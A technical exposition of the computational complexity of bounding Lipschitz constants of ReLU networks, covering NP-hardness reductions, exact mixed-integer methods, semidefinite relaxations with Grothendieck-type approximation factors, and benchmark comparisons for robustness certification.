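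The pattern for the largest cut occurs when the input is 1 on edges leaving S, −1 on edges entering S, and 0 elsewhere. If the largest cut has C edges, the Lipschitz constant is C in ℓ∞ and √C in ℓ2. For a triangle, C = 2. By Håstad's theorem on cuts, it is therefore NP-hard to approximate the ℓ∞ constant within any factor below 17/16, or the ℓ2 constant within any factor below about 1.03.

In ℓ1 this network's constant is always 1, so that norm needs a different proof. In their 2026 zonotope paper, Froese and colleagues reuse their clique network, whose T spikes can all be active at once only if there is a clique. They add an input that shifts all the others together. If there is a clique, the slope in that direction reaches 8T². Otherwise the constant is at most 8T² − 8 in every ℓp norm. For T = 10 these values are 800 and 792, which differ by one per cent, and the percentage shrinks as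 T grows. The proof therefore rules out exact computation in all these norms but shows little about approximation.

### From independent sets to gradients

With two hidden layers, approximation becomes hard too. Jordan and Dimakis reduce from the maximum independent set problem, which is to find the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two joined by an edge. Zuckerman proved in 2007 that approximating the size of this set within a factor of $n^{1-c}$ is NP-hard for every c > 0, where n is the number of vertices. Since the size is always between 1 and n, this rules out almost any useful estimate.

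The network has one input $x_i$ per vertex. A value near 1 means that the vertex is in the set, and a value near −1 means that it is out. The first hidden layer clips each input to the range from −1 to 1:

$$\psi(x) = \max(0,\, x + 1) - \max(0,\, x - 1) - 1.$$

The second hidden layer has one unit per vertex. If vertex i has d(i) neighbours, its unit computes max(0, $I_i$) with

$$I_i = \psi(x_i) - \sum_{j \text{ adjacent to } i} \psi(x_j) - \big(d(i) + 1 - \varepsilon\big),$$

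where ε is small, for example 1/(n + 2). The first two terms together contain d(i) + 1 clipped values, each contributing at most 1. For the unit to be on, every one of them must contribute more than 1 − ε. So $x_i$ is above 1 − ε and all its neighbours' inputs are below −1 + ε. Two adjacent vertices cannot both meet this condition, and the units that are on always form an independent set.

The output is

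$$h(x) = \sum_i \frac{\max(0,\, I_i)}{d(i) + 1}.$$

When unit i is on, its gradient has an entry of at most 1 for its own vertex and entries of at least −1 for the neighbours. After division by d(i) + 1, the unit adds at most 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, so the norm is at most the number of units that are on.

This limit is reached when the inputs in the largest independent set are slightly below 1 and all other inputs are slightly above −1. Every unit in the set is then on and contributes its full gradient. These contributions don't cancel, because a vertex in the set receives only its own positive entry and a vertex outside it receives only negative ones. The ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly the size of the largest independent set.

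A path of three vertices, with 2 in the middle, shows both kinds of pattern. Let ε = 0.2:

| Input | Units on | Gradient | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, −0.95, 0.95) | 1 and 3 | (1/2, −1, 1/2) | 2 |
| (−0.95, 0.95, −0.95) | 2 | (−1/3, 1/3, −1/3) | 1 |

For the ℓ1 constant, Jordan and Dimakis need a single large entry in the gradient. They add an input that enters unit i with weight d(i) + 1, and they double the threshold and the divisor. Each unit that is on then adds 1/2 to the gradient entry for the new input. No other entry is larger, so the constant is half the size of the largest independent set.

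Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but P ≠ NP is enough, because Zuckerman's result needs only that. The d in their excluded factor $d^{1-c}$ is ambiguous, since it is the number of inputs in the theorem and the encoding size in the discussion. The proof supports reading it as the number of inputs. The network has n inputs and 3n hidden units, but its number of weights grows with the number of edges in the graph. If the graph is dense and the network has N weights, n is only about √N. Sparse graphs don't improve this ratio in hard instances, because they always contain large independent sets. The excluded factor is therefore closer to √N when measured by encoding size.

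### Every factor fails with two hidden layers

Froese and colleagues extend the hardness result to every approximation factor. They take a one-hidden-layer network whose output is positive somewhere exactly when a hard problem has the answer "yes", and pass that output through one more ReLU. For the Positive Cut network φ, this gives max(0, φ(x)). If the graph has no positive cut, this function and its Lipschitz constant are both 0. Otherwise the constant is positive, so approximating it within any factor would solve Positive Cut.

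For output bounds, the corresponding proof depended on where zero lay. A Lipschitz constant does not change when a number is added to the output, so that objection has no force here. One might still object to networks that compute nothing at all. Adding a separate input y answers this:

$$y + K\max(0,\, \varphi(x)).$$

The ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is 1 if there is no positive cut and at least 1 + 2K if there is one, where K can again be exponentially large.

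One hidden layer allows a polynomial-time guarantee. First merge any units that switch at the same boundary, and let $u_i$ be the amount by which the gradient jumps at boundary i. The gradients on the two sides differ by $u_i$, so at least one has a norm of at least $\|u_i\|/2$, and so does L. Now compute the gradient a on any one piece. Every other gradient differs from a by a sum of some of the jumps, with signs, which gives

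$$L \;\le\; \|a\| + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|u_i\| \;\le\; (2n + 1)\,L$$

for a network with n hidden units. The middle expression is easy to compute, so a factor of 2n + 1 is always achievable, in any norm. It is a poor guarantee for a large network, but no finite guarantee exists with a second hidden layer if P ≠ NP.

### Exact computation and measured errors

Exact computation is still possible for small networks. Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, writes the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant over a bounded region as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden unit gets a variable a that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Verifiers of this type model only the computation of the output. LipMIP also models the computation of the gradient, which runs backwards through the layers and multiplies the signal v at each unit by a. The product t = av is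 not linear, but if v lies between known bounds l ≤ 0 and u ≥ 0, four linear inequalities force the right value:

$$la \le t \le ua, \qquad v - u(1-a) \le t \le v - l(1-a).$$

The solver takes exponential time in the worst case. Stopping it early still yields a valid upper bound. Letting a take fractional values also yields one, and turns the problem into a linear program called LipLP.

Jordan and Dimakis used the exact values to measure the errors of other methods. One set of networks had 60 hidden units, distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and was tested over an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1. The other had 10 inputs and 70 hidden units, was trained on synthetic data, and was tested over the unit hypercube.

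| Method | Result | Digits: time | Digits: error | Synthetic: time | Synthetic: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | 0.30 s | −33% |
| CLEVER | estimate | 20.6 s | −37% | 1.8 s | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69.2 s | 0 | 38.8 s | 0 |
| LipLP | upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
| FastLip | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.001 s | +388% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | 20.6 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
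| SeqLip | estimate | 0.02 s | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% |
| Product of layer norms | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

Overestimating the Lipschitz constant by 63 per cent divides the certified radius by 1.63, and overestimating it by 997 per cent divides the radius by about 11. FastLip, which Weng and colleagues published together with Fast-Lin, offers the better trade-off on the small ball, where few units can switch. LipSDP, a semidefinite program, is far more accurate on the hypercube, but it is at a disadvantage on the small ℓ∞ ball because it bounds only the global ℓ2 constant. CLEVER cannot certify a radius because it extrapolates from sampled gradients and can underestimate the constant. An underestimate of 37 per cent would make the supposed radius 1.6 times too large.

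Jordan and Dimakis found that the estimates moved further from the exact constant as a network trained. They also found that an ℓ2 penalty on the weights, a common way to keep a network smooth, left it with a higher Lipschitz constant than no penalty.

### Convex networks and low input dimension

Lipschitz constants are easy to compute for some restricted architectures. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, so the output is a convex function of the input. Froese and colleagues prove that the ℓ1 constant of such a network can be computed in polynomial time, whatever its depth. The dual of the ℓ1 norm is the ℓ∞ norm, so the constant is the largest absolute value that any entry of the gradient can take. Finding the largest and smallest possible values of each entry takes two linear programs per input coordinate. With one hidden layer, no linear programs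 are needed, because the largest possible value of an entry is the sum of the positive weights on that input coordinate, each multiplied by its unit's output weight.

In ℓ∞ the same method requires one linear program for every choice of signs of the d entries, or $2^d$ in total. Ten inputs require 1,024 programs, and an image requires too many to solve. The cut network above has only positive output weights, so the exponential growth is unavoidable if P ≠ NP.

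For the norms between these two, several groups showed independently in 2026 that having few inputs doesn't make the exact problem easy. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) proved this for ℓ2 in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) proved it for every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, and they report that an AI pipeline had also found a proof for ℓ2. Unless FPT = W[1], no algorithm computes these constants in time f(d) times a fixed power of the network's size, even for convex networks with one hidden layer.

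Approximation is easier in this setting. A randomised algorithm by Shenmaier comes within a fraction ε of the constant in time proportional to $(1 + 2/\varepsilon)^d$, times a polynomial. A deterministic algorithm that Cao, Qi and Wang published in 2026 replaces the factor $(1 + 2/\varepsilon)^d$ with $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/2}$ times a factor that depends only on d and the norm. For an error of one per cent and three inputs, $(1 + 2/\varepsilon)^d$ is about 8 million and $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/2}$ is 100. For ten inputs, they are about $10^{23}$ and $10^9$. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, unless FPT = W[1], the way the running time grows with 1/ε must depend on the dimension, at least in ℓ2: no algorithm runs in time f(d) times a polynomial in the network's size and 1/ε.

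For networks with many inputs, *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the Lipschitz constant within a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d/\log d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. It works for any norm and again covers convex networks with one hidden layer. For 784 inputs, the factor is about 11 times an unspecified constant. The algorithm can underestimate the Lipschitz constant with a small probability that the user chooses, so a certificate based on it is not strictly sound.

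None of this carries over to general networks with two hidden layers. Froese and colleagues show that for these networks, approximation, like exact computation, is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs for any approximation factor, unless FPT = W[1].

### The formal Lipschitz constant

Much of the difficulty lies in deciding which on/off patterns can occur. Many practical methods drop that question and bound the formal Lipschitz constant, which Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, define for a network with k hidden layers as

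$$\max_{D_1, \dots, D_k} \big\| W_1^{\top} D_1 W_2^{\top} D_2 \cdots D_k W_{k+1}^{\top} \big\|_q.$$

Here each $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, and q denotes the dual norm. If the entries are the on/off pattern at some input, the product is the gradient at that input. The maximum is over all patterns, including those that no input produces, so it is an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

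A zigzag with five hidden units shows the difference:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x-1) + 2\max(0, x-2) - 2\max(0, x-3) + 2\max(0, x-4).$$

The function's slope is 0 for negative x and then alternates between 1 and −1, so the true constant is 1. The formal constant is 5, which comes from the pattern with the first, third and fifth units on and the other two off. No input produces this pattern, because the fifth unit is on only when x is above 4, and then all five are on. With n units, the formal constant of such a zigzag is n, so the certified radius is n times smaller than the one the true constant would give.

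The formal constant is the largest true constant of any network with the same weights and arbitrary biases. This is because its definition contains no biases, and a suitable choice of biases can turn each hidden unit on or off at x = 0. In the zigzag, for example, moving the kinks of the two negative units from 1 and 3 to 10 and 11 produces a real slope of 5 between 4 and 10.

With one hidden layer, the argument about jumps in the gradient shows that the formal constant is at most 2n times the true one if no two units share a boundary. With two hidden layers, the ratio has no upper bound. The function max(0, φ(x)) has a true constant of 0 whenever the graph has no positive cut, but its formal constant is positive if any edge has positive weight. The formal constant also overestimates the true one for the independent set network, where a complete graph with 100 vertices gives a true ℓ∞ constant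 of 1 and a formal constant of 98.

The product of the layers' norms, which Scaman and Virmaux generalise in their method AutoLip, is looser still. This bound treats each layer's most amplified output direction as if it lined up with the input direction to which the next layer is most sensitive. In an idealised case with random directions, Scaman and Virmaux calculate that this loosens the bound by a factor of about π per hidden layer, or nearly 100 for four hidden layers.

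In convex networks with one hidden layer, the formal and true constants are equal, because the activation pattern that maximises the norm of the gradient always occurs at inputs far enough out in the direction of that gradient. The cut network is convex and has one hidden layer, so computing the formal constant is also NP-hard. But with one hidden layer, the formal constant is the largest norm obtainable by choosing which vectors to add, and semidefinite programs approximate it within a constant factor in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For the zigzag networks, however, even the exact formal constant is n times the true constant.

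## Semidefinite programs with a proven approximation factor

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit that is on adds a fixed vector to the gradient: its input weights multiplied by its output weight. Let A be the matrix with these vectors $a_1, \dots, a_n$ as its columns. The formal Lipschitz constant is the largest norm that one can reach by adding up some of the columns, which Wang and colleagues write as

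$$\max_{y \in \{0,1\}^n} \|Ay\|_q.$$

The dual norm q is ℓ2 for ℓ2 changes and ℓ1 for ℓ∞ changes. Finding the best of the $2^n$ choices is NP-hard in both cases, but a semidefinite program always comes within a factor of about 1.25 of the optimum for ℓ2 changes and 1.78 for ℓ∞ changes. It replaces each on/off choice with a unit vector, a technique that Goemans and Williamson made famous with their 1995 Max-Cut algorithm.

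### Max-Cut with vectors instead of signs

Give each vertex i a sign $x_i$, which is 1 in one group and −1 in the other. An edge ij lies in the cut if the two signs differ, so the size of the cut is the sum of $(1 - x_i x_j)/2$ over all edges. Now replace each sign with a unit vector $v_i$, and each product with an inner product:

$$\max \sum_{ij} \frac{1 - \langle v_i, v_j \rangle}{2}.$$

Signs are the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line. The new problem therefore includes every solution of the old one, so its optimum is an upper bound on the largest cut. For a triangle, the best arrangement is three vectors at 120° to one another. Each edge then contributes 3/4, for a total of 2.25, while the largest cut has 2 edges.

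The vector problem is easier because its objective is a linear function of the inner products. A symmetric matrix contains the inner products of some unit vectors exactly when it has ones on the diagonal and no negative eigenvalues. Maximising a linear function over such matrices is a semidefinite program, or SDP. The same step works for any quadratic problem and is called Shor's relaxation. Wang, Jha and Dvijotham (2023) apply it to a range of verification tasks in *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification*.

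To bound the loss, Goemans and Williamson turn the vectors back into signs at random. They draw a random hyperplane through the origin and give the vectors on one side the sign 1 and those on the other side −1. The hyperplane separates two vectors at an angle θ with probability θ/π, whereas their edge contributed $(1 - \cos\theta)/2$ to the SDP. The ratio of the two is smallest at about 134°:

$$\min_\theta \frac{2\theta}{\pi(1 - \cos\theta)} \approx 0.878.$$

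The expected size of the random cut is therefore at least 0.878 times the SDP's value. Some cut must be at least this large, so the SDP overestimates the largest cut by a factor of at most 1.138. In the triangle, the hyperplane separates each pair with probability 2/3, so the expected cut size is 2 edges, which is the maximum.

Finding a large cut requires rounding the SDP solution, but a verifier needs only the upper bound and can stop after solving the SDP. Rounding is still useful as a check because it produces a lower bound for the same instance, and the gap between the two bounds is often smaller than the theorem's worst case.

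### Nesterov's theorem

Nesterov extended the analysis in 1998 to maximising $\sum M_{ij} x_i x_j$ over signs, for any symmetric matrix M without negative eigenvalues. The SDP again replaces $x_i x_j$ with $\langle v_i, v_j \rangle$. Two rounded signs differ with probability θ/π, so the expected value of their product is

$$1 - \frac{2\theta}{\pi} = \frac2\pi \arcsin \langle v_i, v_j \rangle.$$

The arcsine has the series $t + t^3/6 + 3t^5/40 + \dots$, in which all coefficients are positive. The first term contributes exactly 2/π times the SDP's value to the expected total. The remaining terms cannot reduce this total, because the k-th power of an inner product is itself an inner product, between longer vectors that list all products of k coordinates of the original vectors. For a matrix M without negative eigenvalues and any vectors $p_i$, the sum $\sum M_{ij} \langle p_i, p_j \rangle$ is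 a sum of squared lengths, so it is never negative.

The SDP's value is at most π/2 (about 1.571) times the true maximum. Max-Cut is a special case with a better factor, because all the off-diagonal entries of its matrix M are zero or negative.

### Grothendieck's inequality

The ℓ∞ constant leads to the problem $\max \sum A_{ij} x_i y_j$, where $A$ is an arbitrary matrix and the $x_i$ and $y_j$ are two separate sets of signs. The SDP replaces the signs with unit vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$. Grothendieck proved in the 1950s that the SDP's value is at most a constant times the true maximum, with the same constant for matrices of every size. The smallest such constant is Grothendieck's constant, $K_G$.

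The higher terms of the arcsine series can now be negative, so the argument above fails, but their size is still bounded. The longer vectors, whose inner products are $\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^k$, are still unit vectors, so the sum of $A_{ij}\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^k$ lies between plus and minus the SDP's value for every k. In the series for (2/π) arcsin t, the first coefficient is about 0.637 and the others add up to about 0.363. Plain rounding therefore achieves at least the difference, about 0.273, times the SDP's value, which proves $K_G \le 3.66$.

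Krivine improved this to 1.782 by changing the vectors before the rounding, so that the arcsine cancels. The new unit vectors satisfy

$$\langle u_i', v_j' \rangle = \sin\big(c\,\langle u_i, v_j \rangle\big),$$

and rounding them gives exactly 2c/π times the SDP's value in expectation. One builds them from the same longer vectors, scaled to match the series of the sine, with the minus signs all placed on the side of the $v_j'$. The squared length of each new vector is then $c + c^3/6 + c^5/120 + \dots$, which is sinh c. It has to equal 1, so $c = \ln(1 + \sqrt2)$, or about 0.881, and

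$$K_G \le \frac{\pi}{2\ln(1+\sqrt2)} \approx 1.7822.$$

Krivine conjectured that this was the exact value. Braverman and colleagues disproved that in 2011 without finding a better number of any practical size, and the best lower bound stayed near 1.677 for four decades. Both bounds moved in 2026. Saha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, narrowed the range to between 6π/11, about 1.714, and 1.7818. Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, then proved

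$$1.773 \le K_G \le 1.7799,$$

and their numerical search suggests a value near 1.779. Peng (2026), in *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality*, has a slightly sharper upper bound of 1.77988. For a verifier, the change from 1.7822 to 1.7799 is worth about a tenth of a per cent. The SDP and the numbers it returns stay the same, and only the proof of how good they are has improved.

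### The formal constant as a problem about signs

Max-Cut uses signs, whereas a hidden unit is on or off. Wang and colleagues convert one into the other by writing each $y_i$ as $(1 + x_i)/2$. The 1 in this formula becomes one more sign $x_0$, which is harmless because flipping all the signs together leaves the norm unchanged. In vector form, $y_i$ becomes $(v_0 + v_i)/2$. This equals $v_0$ if the two vectors agree, which corresponds to a unit that is on, and 0 if they are opposite, which corresponds to a unit that is off. The two programs are

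$$\ell_\infty:\ \max \sum_k \Big\| \sum_i A_{ki}\, \frac{v_0 + v_i}{2} \Big\|, \qquad \ell_2:\ \max \Bigg( \sum_k \Big\| \sum_i A_{ki}\, \frac{v_0 + v_i}{2} \Big\|^2 \Bigg)^{1/2},$$

where k runs over the inputs and the norms inside are ordinary lengths.

The square of the ℓ2 constant is a quadratic form of the kind in Nesterov's theorem, so the SDP approximates the square within a factor of π/2 and the constant within √(π/2) ≈ 1.253. For ℓ∞ changes, the constant is a sum of absolute values. Each absolute value is a number times its sign, and these signs are the second set in Grothendieck's inequality, so the approximation factor is $K_G$.

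A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows what can go wrong:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2).$$

Its columns are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Either of them alone has an ℓ1 norm of 2, and so does their sum (2, 0). All these patterns occur at some input, so the formal and the true ℓ∞ constant are both 2. In the SDP, place $v_1$ and $v_2$ at an angle φ on either side of $v_0$. The first input then contributes 1 + cos φ and the second sin φ, and

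$$1 + \cos\varphi + \sin\varphi \;\le\; 1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.414,$$

with equality at 45°. The triangle inequality shows that no other arrangement does better. The SDP gains by turning both units partly on in perpendicular directions, which suits both inputs at once, and it overestimates the constant by a factor of 1.21.

Suppose the input is the origin, where f is 0, and the decision flips when f reaches 4. The largest output in the ℓ∞ ball of radius r is 2r, so the true robustness radius is 2. The SDP bound of 2.414 gives a smaller certified radius, 4/2.414 ≈ 1.66. Rounding the optimal vectors always turns on at least one of the two units, and each of those patterns has norm 2, so the SDP and the rounding together place the constant between 2 and 2.414 without enumerating the patterns. In ℓ2, the SDP is exact for this network and returns 2, the length of (2, 0).

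### Why no fast algorithm has a better factor

The known hardness results concern the problem with signs, $\max \|Ax\|_q$ over x in $\{-1, 1\}^n$. They carry over to networks if every unit gets a mirror image with its input weights negated. Each pair then computes $\max(0, a_i \cdot x) + \max(0, -a_i \cdot x) = |a_i \cdot x|$, and the network is

$$f(x) = \sum_i |a_i \cdot x|.$$

Turning on one unit of a pair adds $a_i$ to the gradient, and turning on the other subtracts it. The network's formal constant is therefore exactly the maximum over signs, and its true constant is the same because the network is convex with one hidden layer. Mirroring the example gives $|x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 - x_2|$, which is twice the larger of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$. Its ℓ∞ constant is still 2, but the SDP's value rises to 2√2, a ratio of 1.41. There are networks whose ratio comes close to $K_G$, but the matrices that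 Heilman and colleagues found for this purpose are far more complicated.

Wang and colleagues cite two theorems on the problem with signs. Briët, Regev and Saket proved in 2017 that approximation for ℓ2 within any factor below √(π/2) is NP-hard. Raghavendra and Steurer proved in 2009 that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, approximation for ℓ∞ within any factor below $K_G$ is also NP-hard. The exact value of $K_G$ is unknown, but the SDP achieves that factor, and no polynomial-time algorithm does better if the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP.

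A unique game consists of a graph, a set of colours and a rule for each edge that matches the colours one to one, so that the colour of one endpoint determines the colour of the other. It is easy to check whether some colouring satisfies every rule by trying each colour at one vertex and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem is no longer easy once a few rules may fail. Specifically, for any small ε and δ, with enough colours, it would be NP-hard to tell games where some colouring satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from games where none satisfies more than a fraction δ. As *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, the conjecture implies that SDPs of this type have the best possible approximation factor for a large class of problems.

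OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) counts it among the most important of several hundred results released that day. The proof comes with code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the code covers the full statement, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). The ℓ∞ hardness result therefore now assumes only P ≠ NP, as the ℓ2 result already did. In *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT*, Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that the same is true of their theorem on satisfiability.

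The same release contains a direct proof for Max-Cut that does not use the conjecture. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), approximating Max-Cut beyond the Goemans–Williamson ratio is NP-hard even on simple unweighted graphs. The best hardness result without the conjecture had been Håstad's factor of 17/16. For the cut network, which has one input per edge and one unit per vertex, the ℓ2 program becomes the Max-Cut program. Its factor on this network is only √1.138, or 1.067, and this too is now optimal.

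These results also apply to the radius. If a constant θ is subtracted from the output of a mirrored network, the radius at the origin is exactly θ/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant, because the original output grows in proportion to the distance from the origin in every direction. If an adversarial example must exceed a margin γ, the radius is (θ + γ)/L. The SDP therefore approximates the ℓ∞ radius of these networks at the origin within $K_G$, and if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has a better factor, whatever the margin. For an arbitrary margin, the Max-Cut networks had ruled out only factors below 17/16.

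### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

For ℓp changes with p above 2, approximation within a constant factor is still possible. For p strictly between 1 and 2, Wang and colleagues report that the problem with signs is hard to approximate even within factors that grow almost as fast as a power of its size. They state this for all p below 2, but p = 1 is an exception, because the largest possible gradient entry is easy to compute with one hidden layer.

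The ℓ2 program can still be used for p = 1.5. The dual norm is then ℓ3, and the ℓ3 norm of a gradient with m entries is at most its ℓ2 norm and at least its ℓ2 norm divided by $m^{1/6}$. The ℓ2 program therefore gives a valid upper bound, with an approximation factor of at most $1.253\, m^{1/6}$, or about 3.8 for 784 inputs. This factor is usable, but it grows with the number of inputs, and the hardness result suggests that some such growth is unavoidable.

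### Two earlier programs

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (ICLR 2018) had already used an SDP for the ℓ∞ constant of networks with one hidden layer, treating it as a heuristic for a hard quadratic problem. Wang and colleagues show that this SDP is essentially the ℓ∞ program above, so it also has an approximation factor of $K_G$.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019 for ℓ2 changes, looks quite different. It starts from how a ReLU transmits a change. Let $w_i$ be the input weights of unit i and $u_i$ its output weight. If the input moves by Δx, the number inside the unit's max moves by $w_i \cdot \Delta x$. The unit's output moves by some amount $\Delta z_i$ in the same direction and at most as far, so

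$$\Delta z_i\,(w_i \cdot \Delta x - \Delta z_i) \ge 0.$$

LipSDP looks for multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and the smallest ζ such that, for all vectors Δx and Δz,

$$\Big(\sum_i u_i\, \Delta z_i\Big)^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\, \Delta z_i\,(w_i \cdot \Delta x - \Delta z_i) \;\le\; \zeta\, \|\Delta x\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the square of the change in the output. The second term is never negative for changes that the network can produce, so the output changes by at most √ζ times the length of Δx. The inequality amounts to a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix that depends linearly on ζ and the multipliers, so this is also an SDP.

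In the example with two hidden units, setting both multipliers to 2 and ζ to 4 satisfies the inequality. If s and t are the sum and the difference of $\Delta z_1$ and $\Delta z_2$, the right side exceeds the left by

$$(s - 2\Delta x_1)^2 + 2(t - \Delta x_2)^2 + 2\Delta x_2^2,$$

which is never negative. LipSDP therefore proves a bound of √4 = 2, which is the exact constant.

Wang and colleagues prove that LipSDP is the dual of their ℓ2 program. The dual is a minimisation problem in which every feasible point gives an upper bound on the original maximum. Here the two optima are equal, so LipSDP also has the factor √(π/2) for one hidden layer. The dual is more practical for verification because any multipliers that satisfy the inequality above give a sound bound, even if the solver stops early. If a solver stops early on the vector program, its value may be below the optimum, so it is not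 a proven upper bound.

This applies to LipSDP-Neuron. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a more precise version, LipSDP-Network, but Pauli and colleagues showed in 2022 that its result is not always an upper bound.

### The true constant and the radius

The approximation factors hold only for the formal constant. With a single input, the SDP computes that constant exactly, so for the zigzag with n units it returns n, although the true constant is 1. The ratio can't get much worse with one hidden layer, because the SDP's value is at most the sum of the columns' norms, which is at most 2n times the true constant if no two units share a boundary. But adding up the norms gives the same guarantee without solving an SDP.

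The proven factors don't bound the error in the radius either. For the earlier network h, which is steep only close to the starting input, the SDP returns the exact Lipschitz constant, but the certified radius is still about 50 times smaller than the true one. Mirrored networks avoid this problem at the origin only because their output rises at a constant rate in each direction.

### Measured improvements

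Wang and colleagues implemented their programs in a tool called GeoLIP and tested it on networks that classify handwritten digits. They compared it with LiPopt, a method by Latorre and colleagues that uses a sequence of increasingly precise linear programs, and with the product of the layers' norms. They also computed gradients at 200,000 random inputs, the largest of which is a lower bound on the true constant. All the values are for ℓ∞ changes:

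| Hidden layers | GeoLIP | LiPopt | Product of layer norms | Largest sampled gradient | Exact formal constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 16 units | 185.2 | 259.4 | 578.5 | 175.2 | 175.2 |
| One, 256 units | 425.0 | 1,011.7 | 2,697.4 | 307.0 | not computed |
| Seven, 64 units each | 8,327 | not computed | 82,370,000 | 1,131 | not computed |

With 16 units, GeoLIP's bound is 5.7 per cent too high, far less than the 78 per cent that the theorem allows. The largest sampled gradient equals the exact formal constant, so the true constant must have the same value, and ignoring the biases adds no error here. With 256 units, the SDP bound is at most 38 per cent above the true constant. It is 58 per cent lower than LiPopt's bound, so the certified radius is 2.4 times as large as with LiPopt and 6.3 times as large as with the product of norms.

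The vector program took 22 seconds per class for 16 units and 71 seconds for 256, while LiPopt took 1,572 and 2,690 seconds, although the two tools use different solvers. For 16 units, enumerating all 65,536 patterns was faster than either, at under 5 seconds. Each additional unit doubles the number of patterns, so enumeration is infeasible for 256 units.

### Deeper networks

With two or more hidden layers, each entry of the formal gradient multiplies choices from different layers, so the objective becomes a polynomial of higher degree. The rounding arguments above no longer apply because they handle only products of two signs. Maximizing a polynomial over a cube can encode finding the largest independent set of a graph, so no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant factor for polynomials in general unless P = NP. The polynomials for formal constants are a special case, for which a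 constant factor may still be possible, but Wang and colleagues don't prove one.

They do extend the program itself, starting from the dual. Every unit in every layer gets a slope condition, like the one in LipSDP, that relates the unit's change to the changes in the previous layer. Summing these conditions with nonnegative multipliers as weights again gives an SDP whose feasible points give sound bounds. For ℓ2 changes, the same construction reproduces LipSDP-Neuron for deep networks.

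In the network with seven hidden layers, this bound is nearly 10,000 times lower than the product of norms and took about five and a half minutes per class to compute. LiPopt could not handle a network this deep, because the degree of its programs has to be at least the number of layers, and even degree 3 would have taken an estimated 200 hours for a single hidden layer of 8 units. The SDP's value is still 7.4 times the largest sampled gradient. Sampling can miss the steepest region, and the formal constant can exceed the true one, so we can't tell from this measurement how much of that factor comes from the relaxation.

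## Semidefinite bounds on the output itself

A Lipschitz certificate is computed as if the network had its steepest slope all the way to the decision boundary, even if that slope occurs far from the input. A verifier can avoid this by bounding the output over one particular ball. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives an SDP that does so for ReLU networks of any depth. Its bound has a constant approximation factor for one class of networks, but the factor can be infinite when output weights can be negative, even with three inputs and one hidden layer.

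### ReLU as three constraints

The number z equals max(0, p) exactly when

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge p, \qquad z^2 = zp.$$

The third constraint forces z to be 0 or p, and the first two ensure that it is the larger of these. Interval bounds on an input can also be written as a quadratic constraint, since $l \le x \le u$ is equivalent to $x^2 \le (l+u)x - lu$.

Take a network with one hidden layer, leave out the biases for simplicity, and list a 1, the inputs and the hidden values in one vector v = (1, x, z). The matrix $P = vv^{\top}$ contains every product of two entries of v. Write P[xz] for the entry that holds the product of x and z, and P[x] for the one that holds 1 times x. All the constraints are then linear in the entries of P, and so is the output. The only difficult requirement left is that P has the form $vv^{\top}$, or in other words has rank one. The SDP drops it and asks only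 that P have no negative eigenvalues, written $P \succeq 0$:

$$\begin{aligned} \max\ & \textstyle\sum_i c_i\, P[z_i] \\ \text{subject to}\ & P[z_i] \ge 0, \quad P[z_i] \ge \textstyle\sum_j W_{ij} P[x_j], \quad P[z_i^2] = \textstyle\sum_j W_{ij} P[x_j z_i], \\ & P[x_j^2] \le (l_j + u_j) P[x_j] - l_j u_j, \quad P[1] = 1, \quad P \succeq 0. \end{aligned}$$

If the optimal P has rank one, its first column contains an actual input and the hidden values the network computes from it. The network attains the bound at that input, so the bound is exact and the input is the worst one in the box.

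A solution of higher rank can be read as describing random numbers x and z, because every matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a 1 in the corner contains the means and mean products of some random numbers. The constraints then hold only on average. For example, a single unit max(0, x) on the interval from −8 to 0 has a true maximum of 0, but the SDP returns 1. Its solution corresponds to an input that is 4 with probability 1/4 and −4 with probability 3/4, so the mean of max(0, x) is 1. The input 4 lies outside the interval, but the constraint x² ≤ −8x holds on average because the mean of x is −2 and the mean of x² is 16.

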